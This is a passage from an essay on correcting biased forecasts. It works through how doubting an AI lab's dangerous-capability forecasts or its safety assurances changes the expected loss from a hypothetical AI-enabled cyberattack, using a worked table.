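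The remedy is to use complete lists wherever they exist, such as state audits of every grant or tournaments whose organizers record every answer. The objection applies more strongly to the self-driving car record and Michigan's front pages, because writers and editors chose those cases. Corrections based on them should be smaller than the raw numbers imply.

### Dangerous capabilities and safety assurances

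A lab's forecast that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous can be reason to act now, even if such forecasts usually run late. Suppose a lab expects a dangerous ability in two years, but similar abilities have typically taken twice as long as forecast, so we expect it in four. Suppose also that protecting hospitals and power companies would take three years. If the ability arrives in four years, a government that starts now will finish a year before it does. A government that waits two years to see whether the lab was right will finish a year after.

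For dangerous abilities, planners should therefore pay most attention to the early end of the range of dates, just as a town with no spare money budgets for the high end of a road's estimated cost. Even a 10 percent chance that a dangerous ability will arrive on time may be a good reason to start preparing, although a shop has good reason to wait if a robot has the same chance of launching on time.

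Doubting a safety assurance raises the estimated danger, whereas doubting a capability forecast lowers it. For example, a hypothetical lab says there is a 60 percent chance that its models will be able to carry out a cyberattack causing $40 billion in damage within a few years, and that its safeguards would stop such an attack 99 percent of the time. For simplicity, someone attempts exactly one attack if the models become capable of it. The expected loss is the chance that the models gain this ability, times the chance that the safeguards fail, times the damage.

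A sceptical listener lowers the estimated chance of the ability to 20 percent and thinks the safeguards would fail 30 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The government can spend $1 billion on a programme that would halve the damage.

| Statements that the listener discounts | Calculation | Expected loss | Saved by the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 × 0.01 × $40bn | $0.24bn | $0.12bn |
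| Capability only | 0.2 × 0.01 × $40bn | $0.08bn | $0.04bn |
| Safety only | 0.6 × 0.3 × $40bn | $7.2bn | $3.6bn |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.3 × $40bn | $2.4bn | $1.2bn |

Someone who distrusts both statements expects ten times the loss of someone who believes both, and would pay for the programme. Someone who dismisses the capability forecast as hype but accepts the safety assurance expects the smallest loss, but needs a reason to trust the same lab more about its safeguards than about its progress.

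Discounting the assurance has such a large effect because the lab claims to be almost certain. Lowering the chance of the ability from 60 to 20 percent divides the expected loss by three. Lowering the safeguards' success rate by only four points, from 99 to 95 percent, multiplies the expected loss by five because the failure rate rises from 1 to 5 percent.

The case for the programme is fairly fragile, even for the listener who doubts both statements. If the chance of the ability were 15 percent instead of 20, the programme would save $0.9 billion, less than it would cost. The damage figure needs as much scrutiny as the probabilities, since a big enough imagined disaster can justify almost any expense. Measures that would be useful even if the forecast never came true, such as repairing known software flaws, are easier to defend.

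Some assurances hold mainly because a model's abilities are still limited, as METR concluded about Anthropic's. To judge how long such an assurance will last, a listener should assume the fastest plausible progress, not the discounted forecast.
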